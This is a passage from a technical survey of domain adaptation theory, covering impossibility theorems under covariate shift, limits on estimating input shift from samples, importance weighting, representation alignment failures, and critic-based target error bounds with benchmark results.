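Covariate shift sets the label part to zero, but it doesn't determine the labels of inputs that the source never produces. Suppose that a share $q$ of target inputs falls in a region $B$ where the source has no probability. Consider two worlds that agree everywhere except in $B$, where some rule $g$ labels the inputs in one world and every label is the opposite in the other. In each world, a single labelling rule covers both domains, so covariate shift holds in both.

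The source sample and the unlabelled target sample have the same distribution in the two worlds, so any learning algorithm produces the same distribution of models in both. But each prediction in $B$ is wrong in exactly one of them. For every model $w$, therefore,

$$R_{Q_1}(w)+R_{Q_2}(w)\ge q,$$

and in at least one world the error is $q/2$ or more. A model that is right throughout $B$ in the first world has an error $q$ higher in the second.

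The same argument limits certificates. Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit on a fixed model's target error that is valid with 95% probability in each world. Since the procedure receives the same data in both worlds, its limit must be at least as large as the higher of the two errors with probability at least 90%, even when the world with the lower error is the real one.

If 5% of target cases are new, they add at most five percentage points to the error, the same limit that total variation gave earlier. If all of them are new, $q=1$ and a model's errors in the two worlds add up to 1. Every model therefore has an error of at least one half in at least one world, so in one of the worlds the algorithm has at least a one-half probability of producing a model with an error that large. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH hardly overlap, so they come close to this case.

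### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions: that the inputs are similar, that the joint error is small, and that covariate shift holds. The first two together are enough for learning, because Ben-David and colleagues' bound is then small. Covariate shift cannot replace either one. Redko and colleagues give the exact statements for a learner that has any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs:

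| | Small joint error, dissimilar inputs | Similar inputs, large joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the class | On some set of inputs, the regions that its classifiers label 1 are nested, and there are more than two of them | Its VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs |
| What holds | Covariate shift, and a joint error of at most $\epsilon$ | Covariate shift, and an $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence of at most $\epsilon$ |
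| Conclusion | For some labelling rule, the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½ | The same |

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In both theorems, $\epsilon$ can be any positive number. The source and the target inputs are fixed first, and the bad labelling rule may then depend on the learner and the sample sizes.

Threshold classifiers, which label a number 1 if it lies below some cutoff, show why the first theorem holds. If all source inputs are at 0.2 with label 1 and all target inputs are at 0.8, cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9 both fit the source perfectly but give opposite labels on the target. Whichever cutoff is correct makes no errors in either domain, so the joint error is zero either way. Without target labels, the learner can only guess which one is correct.

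An example for the second theorem, adapted from one that Redko and colleagues describe, has 1,000 points spaced 0.001 apart, alternating between target and source. Every target point has label 1 and every source point has label 0. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and the shares of the source and the target in any interval differ by at most 0.002. Threshold classifiers therefore can barely distinguish the source inputs from the target inputs. But a threshold that is perfect on the source gets at least 99.8% of the target wrong, and the joint error is 0.998. A more sophisticated learner would do no better in general, since the source data are compatible with any labels on the target points.

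"Small divergence" in this theorem means small for the class in question. The two sets of points don't overlap, so KL is infinite in both directions and total variation is 1, but the Wasserstein distance between the inputs is only 0.001. So a small Wasserstein distance doesn't make covariate shift safe either, unless the labels vary smoothly with the input or the distance takes labels into account.

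Reweighting is a common response to covariate shift: the developer gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. The 2010 paper warns that this can backfire. Suppose source inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while target inputs are uniform on $[0.9,1]$. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong on every target case if covariate shift holds. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and removes all the errors. But if the target labels are 0 instead, the original threshold was perfect and reweighting makes every prediction wrong. The developer's data are the same in both cases. (Redko and colleagues print the second target label as 1, but the error rates they report fit only 0.)

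### When the source covers the target

New inputs are not the only difficulty. In 2012, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied problems in which the source gives every input at least half its target probability. Covariate shift holds, and a known class of VC dimension 1 contains a classifier with no target errors. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact result. For every finite set of $N$ possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\epsilon+\delta<\tfrac12$, if the numbers $s$ of labelled source examples and $t$ of unlabelled target examples satisfy

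$$s+t<\sqrt{\big(1-2(\epsilon+\delta)\big)N}.$$

With 100 yes-or-no features there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs. For $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the learner would need about 870 trillion examples.

This is a limit on sample size, so unlike the two-worlds argument, it disappears with unlimited data. It concerns finding a good model rather than checking one. Under the same conditions, any fixed model satisfies $R_Q(w)\le2R_P(w)$ because no input is more than twice as common in the target, so a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. Finding a good model is hard because the known class may not contain a good classifier for the source. Ben-David notes that if it does, ordinary training on source data is enough.

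Unlabelled target data can be valuable. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled, and only as many labelled ones are needed as in ordinary learning. Redko and colleagues describe a case where no amount of source data is enough on its own. In a one-dimensional version, the points −1, 0 and 1 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and are equally common in the source. Half the target cases are at 0, and the rest are either all at −1 or all at 1. A classifier with a single cutoff can label −1 and 0 correctly, or 0 and 1, but not all three points, and choosing the wrong pair gives a 50% error. A few unlabelled target inputs are enough to identify the right pair.

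### Averaging over possible worlds

The impossibility theorems concern the worst labelling rule. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead assumes a known probability distribution over the source inputs, the target inputs and the labelling rule. It also assumes covariate shift and that each input determines its label. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label under the rules that remain possible given the data.

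In one example, a cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Target inputs are uniform on this interval, while source inputs cover only −2 to −1 and 1 to 2. The source labels give no information about the cutoff, so the best guess is 0 and the average error is 25%. If the source extends inward to −½ and ½, its labels determine the cutoff half the time, and the average error falls to about 6%. The KL divergence from target to source is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

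Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by $U$, the average entropy of the target labels in bits. With $k>2$ classes, every learner's average error is at least $(U-1)/\log_2(k-1)$. With two classes, their lower limit is $U^2/4+e^2$, where $e$ is the optimal error. In the first version of the cutoff example, $U$ is 0.72 and the limit is 19%. The two-class limit is less useful than the one for more classes, because anyone who can calculate it already knows the optimal error.

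Unlabelled data can reveal labels in this framework if the assumed distribution links inputs to labels. In another example, the boundary between the classes always passes through the centre of the target inputs. The source labels show which side is positive, the target inputs show where the boundary lies, and the optimal error is zero even though the domains don't overlap. This result depends on the link being real, and a developer rarely knows such a distribution. Low average error over possible worlds also doesn't bound the error in the actual one. Methods that bound target error from unlabelled data get past this limit by adding their own conditions.

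### Concept shift without overlap

When the inputs don't overlap, it isn't even clear what concept shift means. The usual definition compares $P_{Y|X}$ and $Q_{Y|X}$ at the same input, but $P_{Y|X}$ is arbitrary at inputs that the source never produces. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, compare nearby inputs instead. They pair source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, the method behind Wasserstein distance, with an added entropy penalty. Concept shift is then the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. Their bound is

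$$R_Q(w)\le R_P(w)+L_wL_1\,C_X+L_2\,C_{Y|X},$$

where $C_X$ is the transport cost for the inputs, including the penalty, and $C_{Y|X}$ is the new concept shift. The model's output must be $L_w$-Lipschitz in the input, and the loss must be $L_1$-Lipschitz in the prediction and $L_2$-Lipschitz in the label.

For the alternating points, covariate shift holds under the old definition and there is no concept shift. Without the penalty, the new definition pairs each target point with a source point 0.001 away that has the opposite label, so the input shift is 0.001 and the concept shift is 1. The penalty makes the pairing unique, but it also pairs each input partly with more distant ones, so two identical domains can show some concept shift. The new definition matches the old one only when the penalty is zero.

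Chen and Xia describe their bound as estimable from samples, but their estimator for concept shift requires labelled examples from both domains, and a developer who has those can estimate the target error directly. Having a separate term for concept shift is more useful for diagnosing poor transfer. They trained a network to predict enzyme stability on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly slightly above the measured errors, and Chen and Xia attribute the poor transfer between families to a large concept shift.

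## Estimating the input shift from unlabelled target data

Under covariate shift, the label part of the divergence is zero, so only the difference between the input distributions $P_X$ and $Q_X$ remains. A developer can estimate this difference from $n$ source inputs and $m$ unlabelled target inputs. But a generalization bound needs an upper limit on it that holds with a stated confidence, and samples can provide such a limit only for some measures of the difference.

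### KL has no upper limit from samples

Suppose 1 target input in 10,000 comes from a new type of scanner and looks like nothing the source produces. Then $D(Q_X\|P_X)$ is infinite. A sample of 1,000 target inputs contains none of these inputs with probability $0.9999^{1000}\approx90\%$, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from a target without the new scanner.

This rules out a useful confidence limit. A 95% upper limit that is valid for every target can be finite in at most 5% of samples from the target with the new scanner. About 90% of those samples contain no new images, so on a target without the scanner the limit can be finite at most $0.05/0.90\approx5.5\%$ of the time. This bound approaches 5% as the new type becomes rarer. The procedure must therefore return infinity at least 95% of the time, even when source and target are identical and the developer knows $P_X$ exactly.

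The problem remains when every input has some probability under the source. For example, a sensor reading might be normal with standard deviation 1 in the source, while 1 in 10,000 target readings comes from the same distribution shifted by 200 units. The divergence is now finite, but at 2 nats it makes the square-root bound vacuous for an error rate, even though the shifted readings can change the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

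*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for entropy, also by mixing in a rare component, and sketches the same argument for mutual information and KL. It obtains confidence limits for entropy by assuming a known bounded range and a density with a known maximum slope. Estimation becomes impossible again without either assumption, and neither can be confirmed from the sample.

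Estimators of KL divergence usually assume that the ratio $Q_X/P_X$ is at most some $u$. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that without such a bound, no estimator is consistent over all pairs of distributions, even when the number of possible inputs is finite. If the bound holds and there are $k$ possible inputs, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) finds that the developer needs more than about $k/\ln k$ target inputs and $uk/\ln k$ source inputs. But the bound on the ratio already implies $D(Q_X\|P_X)\le\ln u$ without any data, so much of the guarantee comes from the assumption.

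Samples can give a lower bound on KL, but the sample size limits how large that bound can be. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that when $P_X is known exactly and $m$ target inputs are available, a lower bound on $D(P_X\|Q_X)$ that is valid for all distributions will almost never exceed $\ln m$. The proof replaces the target with a mixture that contains a share $1/m$ of the source. The divergence from the source to this mixture is at most $\ln m$, yet at least a quarter of samples of $m$ inputs from the mixture contain none from the added part. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit when both distributions are known only through samples.

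The ceiling hardly matters for error rates, because 2 nats already makes the bound vacuous and $\ln m$ exceeds 2 with eight or more inputs. It matters more for mutual information, where McAllester and Stratos put the ceiling at $2\ln N+5$ for $N$ samples. Each sample of the pair $(W,S)$ requires retraining on fresh data, and a hundred such runs could not certify that $I(W;S)$ is above about 14 nats, however large the true value is.

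### Wasserstein distance and mean discrepancy

Rare inputs do less damage to Wasserstein distance if no two inputs can be more than some known distance $B$ apart, as with pixel values in a fixed range. Let $\hat P_n$ and $\hat Q_m$ be the two samples, treated as distributions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$W_1(P_X,Q_X)\le W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_m)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)}.$$

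This holds because the distance between samples is, on average, at least the distance between the distributions. Replacing one source input changes the sample distance by at most $B/n$ (or $B/m$ for a target input), so McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far that distance is likely to fall below its average. With 10,000 source and 10,000 target inputs, the second term is only $0.017B$ at 95% confidence.

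The first term requires the most data. In $d>2$ dimensions, two samples of size $n$ from the same distribution typically lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, because the nearest point to a given input in the other sample is usually about that far away. The table ignores constant factors.

| Dimensions | Distance between two samples of 10,000, no shift | Sample size needed to reduce it to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
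| 3 | 0.05 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 0.40 | $10^{20}$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | $10^{200}$ |

So the limit is valid in high dimensions but far too loose to show that a small shift is small. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) adds further corrections of order $n^{-1/d}$ to the sample distance, with constants that depend on the unknown distributions. The inequality above needs no such corrections when the inputs are bounded.

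Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has a sampling error of about $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. It is defined using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, such as the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. The kernel defines a space of smooth functions with a norm, and MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under $P_X$ and its mean under $Q_X$, over all functions of norm at most 1. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and no shift, the 95% upper limit on MMD is typically about 0.04.

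To turn this into a bound on risk, let $\rho_w(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$, which is the same in both domains under covariate shift. Then

$$|R_Q(w)-R_P(w)|\le\|\rho_w\|\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_X,Q_X).$$

The norm is finite only if $\rho_w$ belongs to the kernel's space. An error rate that jumps at the decision boundary does not belong to the Gaussian kernel's space, and even very smooth functions can have large norms. The bump $\rho_w(x)=e^{-\|x\|^2/4\sigma^2}$ has norm $(4/3)^{d/4}$, which is 1.07 in one dimension and about 1,330 in a hundred. Multiplying the second value by 0.04 gives a limit of about 50 on a loss that never exceeds 1. A wider kernel fitted to this bump would reduce the norm to 1, but the developer would have to know $\rho_w$ on target inputs as well to choose it.

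### Importance weighting

A developer can also skip the divergence and estimate the target risk directly. Give each source example the weight $\omega(x)=Q_X(x)/P_X(x)$. If covariate shift holds and the source can produce every target input, then

$$R_Q(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\big[\omega(X)\,\ell(w,Z)\big].$$

In the earlier X-ray example, 60% of source images and 84% of target images show a shadow, so images with a shadow get a weight of 1.4 and those without get 0.4. The classifier is wrong on 25% of source images with a shadow and 12.5% of those without. The weighted error is $0.6\times1.4\times0.25+0.4\times0.4\times0.125=23\%$, which is the correct target error under covariate shift. Under label shift, the target error would be 12%, but the weighting would still give 23%.

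Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\omega(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\omega(X_i)^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(Q_X\|P_X)},$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$ because the weights average 1 and their squares average $1+\chi^2$. In the X-ray example, 10,000 source images are worth about 8,065. In the example with 400 features whose means each move by 0.1 standard deviations, $1+\chi^2=e^4\approx54.6$, so 10,000 examples are worth only 183. If the means moved by 0.2 instead, the figure would be about 0.001.

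For a fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, the standard error of the weighted estimate is at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$, or 0.07 in the 400-feature example. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, adapt an existing bound to the harder case of choosing a model by its weighted loss. Their bound assumes exact weights and labels determined by the inputs. For 10,000 examples and a class with pseudo-dimension 10 (the analogue of VC dimension for real-valued losses), it limits the gap to 0.45 when 81% of the sample is effective, and to a vacuous 3.0 when 1.8% is.

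Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding features never increases the effective share in the large-sample limit, and they recommend selecting features before weighting. This can help a lot, but the covariate shift assumption may no longer hold after features are dropped. If illness depends on age and the developer drops age from the inputs, two hospitals with different age profiles can have different illness rates among patients with the same remaining features.

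Weighting fails when the source doesn't cover the target. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the standard error bound no longer applies once the divergence is infinite. The effective sample size may not reveal this. If 95% of target inputs follow the source distribution and 5% fall outside its support, every source example gets a weight of 0.95. The effective sample size is then 100% of the actual one, even though $\chi^2(Q_X\|P_X)$ is infinite and the uncovered inputs could add 5 percentage points to the error. The average weight of 0.95 would reveal the problem, but developers often know the weights only up to a constant and rescale them to average 1.

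### Telling source inputs from target inputs

In practice, the weights often come from a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it trains on equal numbers of both and outputs a probability $c(x)$ that $x$ is a target input, then $c(x)/(1-c(x))$ estimates the weight of $x$.

The same classifier provides evidence of shift. Let $a$ be its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on source inputs and its accuracy on target inputs, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that it labels as target. Then

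$$\mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X)\ge Q_X(A)-P_X(A)=2a-1.$$

A balanced accuracy of 60% on fresh inputs therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. By the same calculation, the accuracy of the network that recognized the hospital of nearly every chest X-ray implies a total variation of at least 0.999.

The usual cutoff of 0.5 can miss a rare shift. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give an example with 12 features in which 1% of the target comes from a displaced group. They tested a random forest on 10,000 inputs from each side. With a cutoff of 0.5, it was right on 51.2% of source inputs and 48.5% of target inputs, so $2a-1$ was slightly negative and gave no evidence of a shift. With a cutoff of 0.7, it was right on 99.87% of source inputs and 0.75% of target inputs. This raised $2a-1$ to only 0.006, but a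 test finds the difference from zero highly significant. The true total variation is just under 0.01.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the shift, but $2a-1$ is a lower bound. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that it falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error minus that of the best possible classifier. A developer whose classifier is 50% accurate therefore can't tell whether the inputs are alike or the classifier is bad.

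Better training can't settle this in general. Suppose the target distribution is uniform over 10 million points drawn from a continuous source distribution. The total variation is 1, because the source gives these points probability zero. But a sample of 1,000 target inputs will contain no repeats about 95% of the time, and without repeats it looks just like a sample from the source. Such a target is contrived, but a guarantee for all distributions would have to cover it. The developer can get an upper limit by counting only the differences that a class of limited VC dimension can detect, as Ben-David and colleagues do, but the joint error then enters the bound.

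### Measuring the shift in a representation

Networks usually turn an image into a much shorter list of numbers before classifying it. Call this representation $T=h(X)$. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same map to both domains can't increase KL, total variation or any other $f$-divergence between them:

$$D(Q_T\|P_T)\le D(Q_X\|P_X).$$

If a classifier's results prove that the representation has shifted, the inputs have therefore shifted too. The inputs can also shift without changing the representation, because $h$ may have discarded the difference. Wasserstein distance can be larger between representations than between inputs, because $h$ can stretch distances, so a developer who uses it also needs a limit on how much $h$ stretches them.

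For a model that uses only $T$, the gap depends on the joint distribution of $T$ and the label, and the label part of the divergence can be nonzero even when it is zero for the original inputs. In the X-ray example under covariate shift, the input part is 0.136 nats and the label part is zero. If the representation discards the shadow and maps every image to the same point, the input part falls to zero. But the illness rate is still 50% in the source and 65% in the target, so the label part becomes 0.046 nats. The total is smaller, as the inequality requires, but the remaining shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

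This cannot happen if the source covers the target inputs and the representation keeps all the information about the label that the source inputs contain. Wang and Mao argue that ordinary training may not produce such a representation, because a large network can lower its training loss by memorizing labels in its weights instead.

### How alignment can hide label mismatch

Alignment methods train the representation so that $P_T$ and $Q_T$ become similar while the source error stays low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment causes the class-swapping described earlier. Source inputs are uniform on $[-1,0]$ with label 1 above $-\tfrac12$, and target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$ with label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A classifier that predicts 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ makes no errors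 in either domain. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform on $[0,1]$, but their labels are then opposite everywhere. Every classifier's source and target errors now add up to 1, so alignment has raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

Their general result covers domains with different class frequencies. Let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here with logarithms to base 2 so that it lies between 0 and 1. It obeys the triangle inequality, so one can go from the source labels to the model's source predictions, then to its target predictions, and finally to the target labels. For yes-or-no labels, the first and last steps are at most the square roots of the two error rates. The middle step is at most the distance between the representations, by data processing. This gives

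$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Y,Q_Y)\le\sqrt{R_P(w)}+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_T,Q_T)+\sqrt{R_Q(w)},$$

and therefore, whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the representations,

$$R_P(w)+R_Q(w)\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_T,Q_T)\big)^2.$$

If 34.2% of images show pneumonia at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, the errors at the two hospitals must add up to at least 8% under perfect alignment. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods combining alignment with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

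A simpler argument gives a stronger limit. If the representations match exactly, the model predicts pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. A model that is perfect at the first hospital therefore predicts it for 34.2% of images at the second, where only 1.2% have it, so at least 33% of its predictions there are wrong. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* and propose a looser goal, which only limits how much more common any representation may be in the target than in the source. A maximum ratio of 1.5 allows a perfect classifier for these two hospitals, but they acknowledge that training may find a bad alignment that also meets the goal.

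Equal class frequencies don't make alignment safe either. In the example on $[0,1]$, half the cases in each domain are positive, so all these lower bounds are zero, but the errors still add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN, an alignment method, on four transfer tasks between digit-image datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source training accuracy kept improving. This pattern fits their theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the difference in class frequencies as the cause.

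In Wang and Mao's experiments on the rotated digits mentioned earlier, alignment by KL divergence raised average accuracy from 58.4% to 86.4%, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 91.2%. DANN averaged only 61.3%. Nearly all the gain from alignment and the penalty came at large angles. At 75 degrees, accuracy was 22.3% without alignment, 68.1% with it, and 78.1% with the penalty as well, while at 15 degrees all three were about 98%.

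These results date from 2022, concern small images and relied on target labels for choosing the models, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### Splitting a change in risk into parts

*TRACE* applies several of these estimates to a different problem. A developer replaces an old model $w$, trained on source data, with a new model $w'$, trained on labelled target data, and wants to know how much the risk on the source changes. An example is a hospital that updates its model for new scanners but still has patients whose images come from the old ones. Assuming covariate shift, Anjidani and colleagues bound the change by

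$$|R_P(w')-R_P(w)|\le G_w+G_{w'}+C(w,w')+(L_w+L_{w'})\,W_1+\text{sampling terms}.$$

$G_w$ and $G_{w'}$ are the two models' ordinary generalization gaps, each on its own training distribution, and can be estimated from held-out data. $C(w,w')$ is the average difference between the models' outputs on target inputs, multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss. The last main term is the Wasserstein distance between the input samples, multiplied by bounds on how fast each model's loss changes with the input. A large $C(w,w')$ suggests that retraining is unstable, and a large Wasserstein distance suggests that the inputs have shifted.

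The constants $L_w$ and $L_{w'}$ are the weak point. Anjidani and colleagues estimate each as a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the gradient lengths on held-out examples. Their guarantee holds only if these estimates are at least as large as the true constants, but a 99th percentile is normally smaller than the largest gradient length even in the same sample. They also measure distance between image features from an existing network, and by default they use 1 as the factor for converting this back to input distance.

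The method ranked updates well in a test with a model trained on photographs and 20 candidate replacements adapted to sketches. A simplified score, computed from the output difference and the shift, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual increase in source risk. At one threshold for harm, the score separated harmful updates from harmless ones perfectly, though a simple baseline using the models' confidence came close, with an AUC of 0.98.

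A second experiment adapted a photograph model to paintings and compared two ways of choosing which paintings to label, one based on MMD and the other on Wasserstein distance. The model's outputs changed much more during labelling with the MMD-based method, and Anjidani and colleagues blame this instability for poor source performance. But in their results, source risk changed less with the MMD-based method, both after 50 labels (3.35 against 5.82) and after 250 (4.48 against 5.11). The bound is also too loose to serve as a guarantee. For the Wasserstein-based method after 250 labels, the average output difference alone was 44.7, almost nine times the actual change in risk.

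## Bounding target error from unlabelled data under a stated condition

The upper bounds in the last section hold for whole families of losses, so they are loose for the one model a developer wants to use. A tighter bound must use a property of that model or its class and a condition on the target labels.

### Training a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from how often two classifiers disagree. For a fixed classifier $w$ and any other classifier $w'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

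$$\Delta(w,w')=Q_X(w\ne w')-P_X(w\ne w').$$

If $w'$ is the true labelling rule $y^*$, then disagreeing with it means making an error, so

$$R_Q(w)=R_P(w)+\Delta(w,y^*).$$

Nobody can compute $\Delta(w,y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic $c$, to agree with $w$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that the true labels do no worse, $\Delta(w,y^*)\le\Delta(w,c)$. Given $n$ held-out labelled source examples and $m$ held-out target inputs, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

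$$R_Q(w)\le\hat R_P(w)+\hat\Delta(w,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}},$$

where the hats denote averages over the held-out data. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. One target input can change the sum by at most $1/m$, but a source example enters both the error and the discrepancy and can change it by $2/n$, which is where the 4 comes from. With 5,000 samples from each side and 99% confidence, the term is 0.048. With 68 target inputs, the smallest number in their tests, it is at least 0.18.

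In the earlier X-ray example, a critic that always predicts "healthy" disagrees with the classifier on exactly the images that show a shadow, which are 60% of the source and 84% of the target. Its discrepancy is 0.24, the largest that any critic based on the shadow can reach. Adding the source error of 20% gives a bound of 44%, before the sampling term. The true target error is 12% under label shift and 23% under covariate shift, so the bound holds in both cases. But if every target label were the opposite of the classifier's prediction, the target error would be 100%, and the bound computed from the same data would still be 44%.

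### What the assumption replaces

Ben-David and colleagues' bound has no such assumption, but it includes the joint error $\lambda$. The critic's bound would too. If $c$ is the best critic in a class, the triangle inequality gives

$$R_Q(w)\le R_P(w)+\Delta(w,c)+\lambda$$

whatever the target labels are. In the X-ray example under label shift this is 76%, the same as before. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption removes the $\lambda$. Their method also fixes one of the two classifiers at the model in use, so the developer searches over single critics instead of pairs.

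The strength of the assumption depends on the class of critics. An unrestricted critic can disagree with $w$ on any set of inputs, so its largest discrepancy is exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X)$. If one labelling rule covers both domains, that rule is a possible critic, so the assumption automatically holds for the critic with the largest discrepancy. But for the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the total variation is at least 0.999, so the bound would be useless.

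Rosenfeld and Garg get smaller values by using only linear critics. These take as input either the network's last layer of features or its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that a new linear layer on existing features is often accurate even after a large shift, and argue that the true labelling is therefore unlikely to be worse for the model than every linear critic.

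This is plausible for many natural shifts, but exceptions are easy to construct. In the earlier example of alternating source and target points, threshold critics reach a discrepancy of at most 0.002. A threshold classifier that is perfect on the source would get a target error bound of 0.2%, but its actual target error is at least 99.8%.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, because subtracting $R_P(w)$ from both sides of one gives the other. The theorem therefore doesn't derive the bound from anything weaker, and confidence in the bound has to come from the argument about simple critics and from past tests. The equivalence also means that the assumption can be checked once target labels are available. Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, in 55.7% of cases for feature critics and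 25.7% for logit critics, among shifts with at least 500 target images and excluding models trained by adversarial alignment. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

An older bound by Pascal Germain and colleagues averages over pairs of classifiers instead of searching for the worst critic. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds the average error of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ that the developer may choose after seeing the data. Take two independent draws from $\rho$. With yes-or-no labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The average error is therefore half the probability $d$ that they disagree plus the probability $e$ that both are wrong, and

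$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\big[R_Q(w)-R_P(w)\big]=\tfrac12(d_Q-d_P)+(e_Q-e_P).$$

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate $|d_Q-d_P|$, which Germain and colleagues call the domain disagreement. The change in $e$ depends on target labels, so the user again has to assume it is small.

### How often the critic's bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their bound on 11 image datasets. The target data included satellite photographs from later years, tumour images from other hospitals, drawings in place of product photos, and new subtypes of familiar objects. They trained networks on source data alone or with one of four methods that also use unlabelled target images, and set the bound's confidence level at 99%.

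For networks trained without adversarial alignment, the bound from logit critics held in 98.9% of cases, which is consistent with one failure in 90. It was 15 percentage points from the true error on average. The bound from feature critics always held but was 28 points away. Some of this slack came from the sampling term in the smallest datasets.

The 98.9% can't be read as the chance that the bound will hold at the next hospital, because the benchmarks aren't a random sample of the shifts that users will meet. The stated confidence doesn't give that chance either, since it covers only sampling error when the assumption is true. Rosenfeld and Garg also chose logits after checking that the resulting bounds stayed valid, and that check required target labels. When they restricted the critic further, to a few principal components of the features, many bounds became invalid. They suggest watching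 how quickly the critic learns to agree with the model on source data, because slow learning was a sign that the critic was too restricted.

They predicted one kind of failure. A critic with a large discrepancy would tell the domains apart, and adversarial alignment methods such as DANN train the representation to prevent this. The discrepancy therefore stays small even if the target labels are badly mismatched. For networks trained this way, the logit bound held in only 75% of cases, and when it failed, it was too low by 5.3 points on average. The feature bound still held in every case, but was on average 19 points above the true error.

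### Estimating accuracy instead of bounding it

Other methods use the same data to produce a best guess of the target error. Garg and colleagues proposed one based on the model's confidence, measured by either the highest class probability or the negative entropy of the class probabilities. They choose a threshold so that the share of held-out source examples scoring below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs that score below the same threshold. For example, if the model has an 8% source error, 8% of the source examples score below the threshold, and if 20% of target inputs do, the estimated target error is 20%.

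The estimates can be very accurate. With the entropy score, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs collected to imitate ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. They were less accurate when the target contained new subtypes. On a dataset of 17 kinds of animals, they were off by an average of 4.2 points when the target contained the same subtypes as the source and 11.4 when it contained new ones. On a dataset of 26 kinds of objects, the average was 18.3 points for new subtypes.

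Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple problem with one reliable feature and one that only correlates with the label. Given enough data, their method estimates target accuracy exactly if the correlation is all that changes. If the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target, the method overestimates accuracy.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared several such estimates with their bound, again leaving out adversarially aligned networks:

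| Method | Average distance from true error (points) | Cases where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average shortfall in the other cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |

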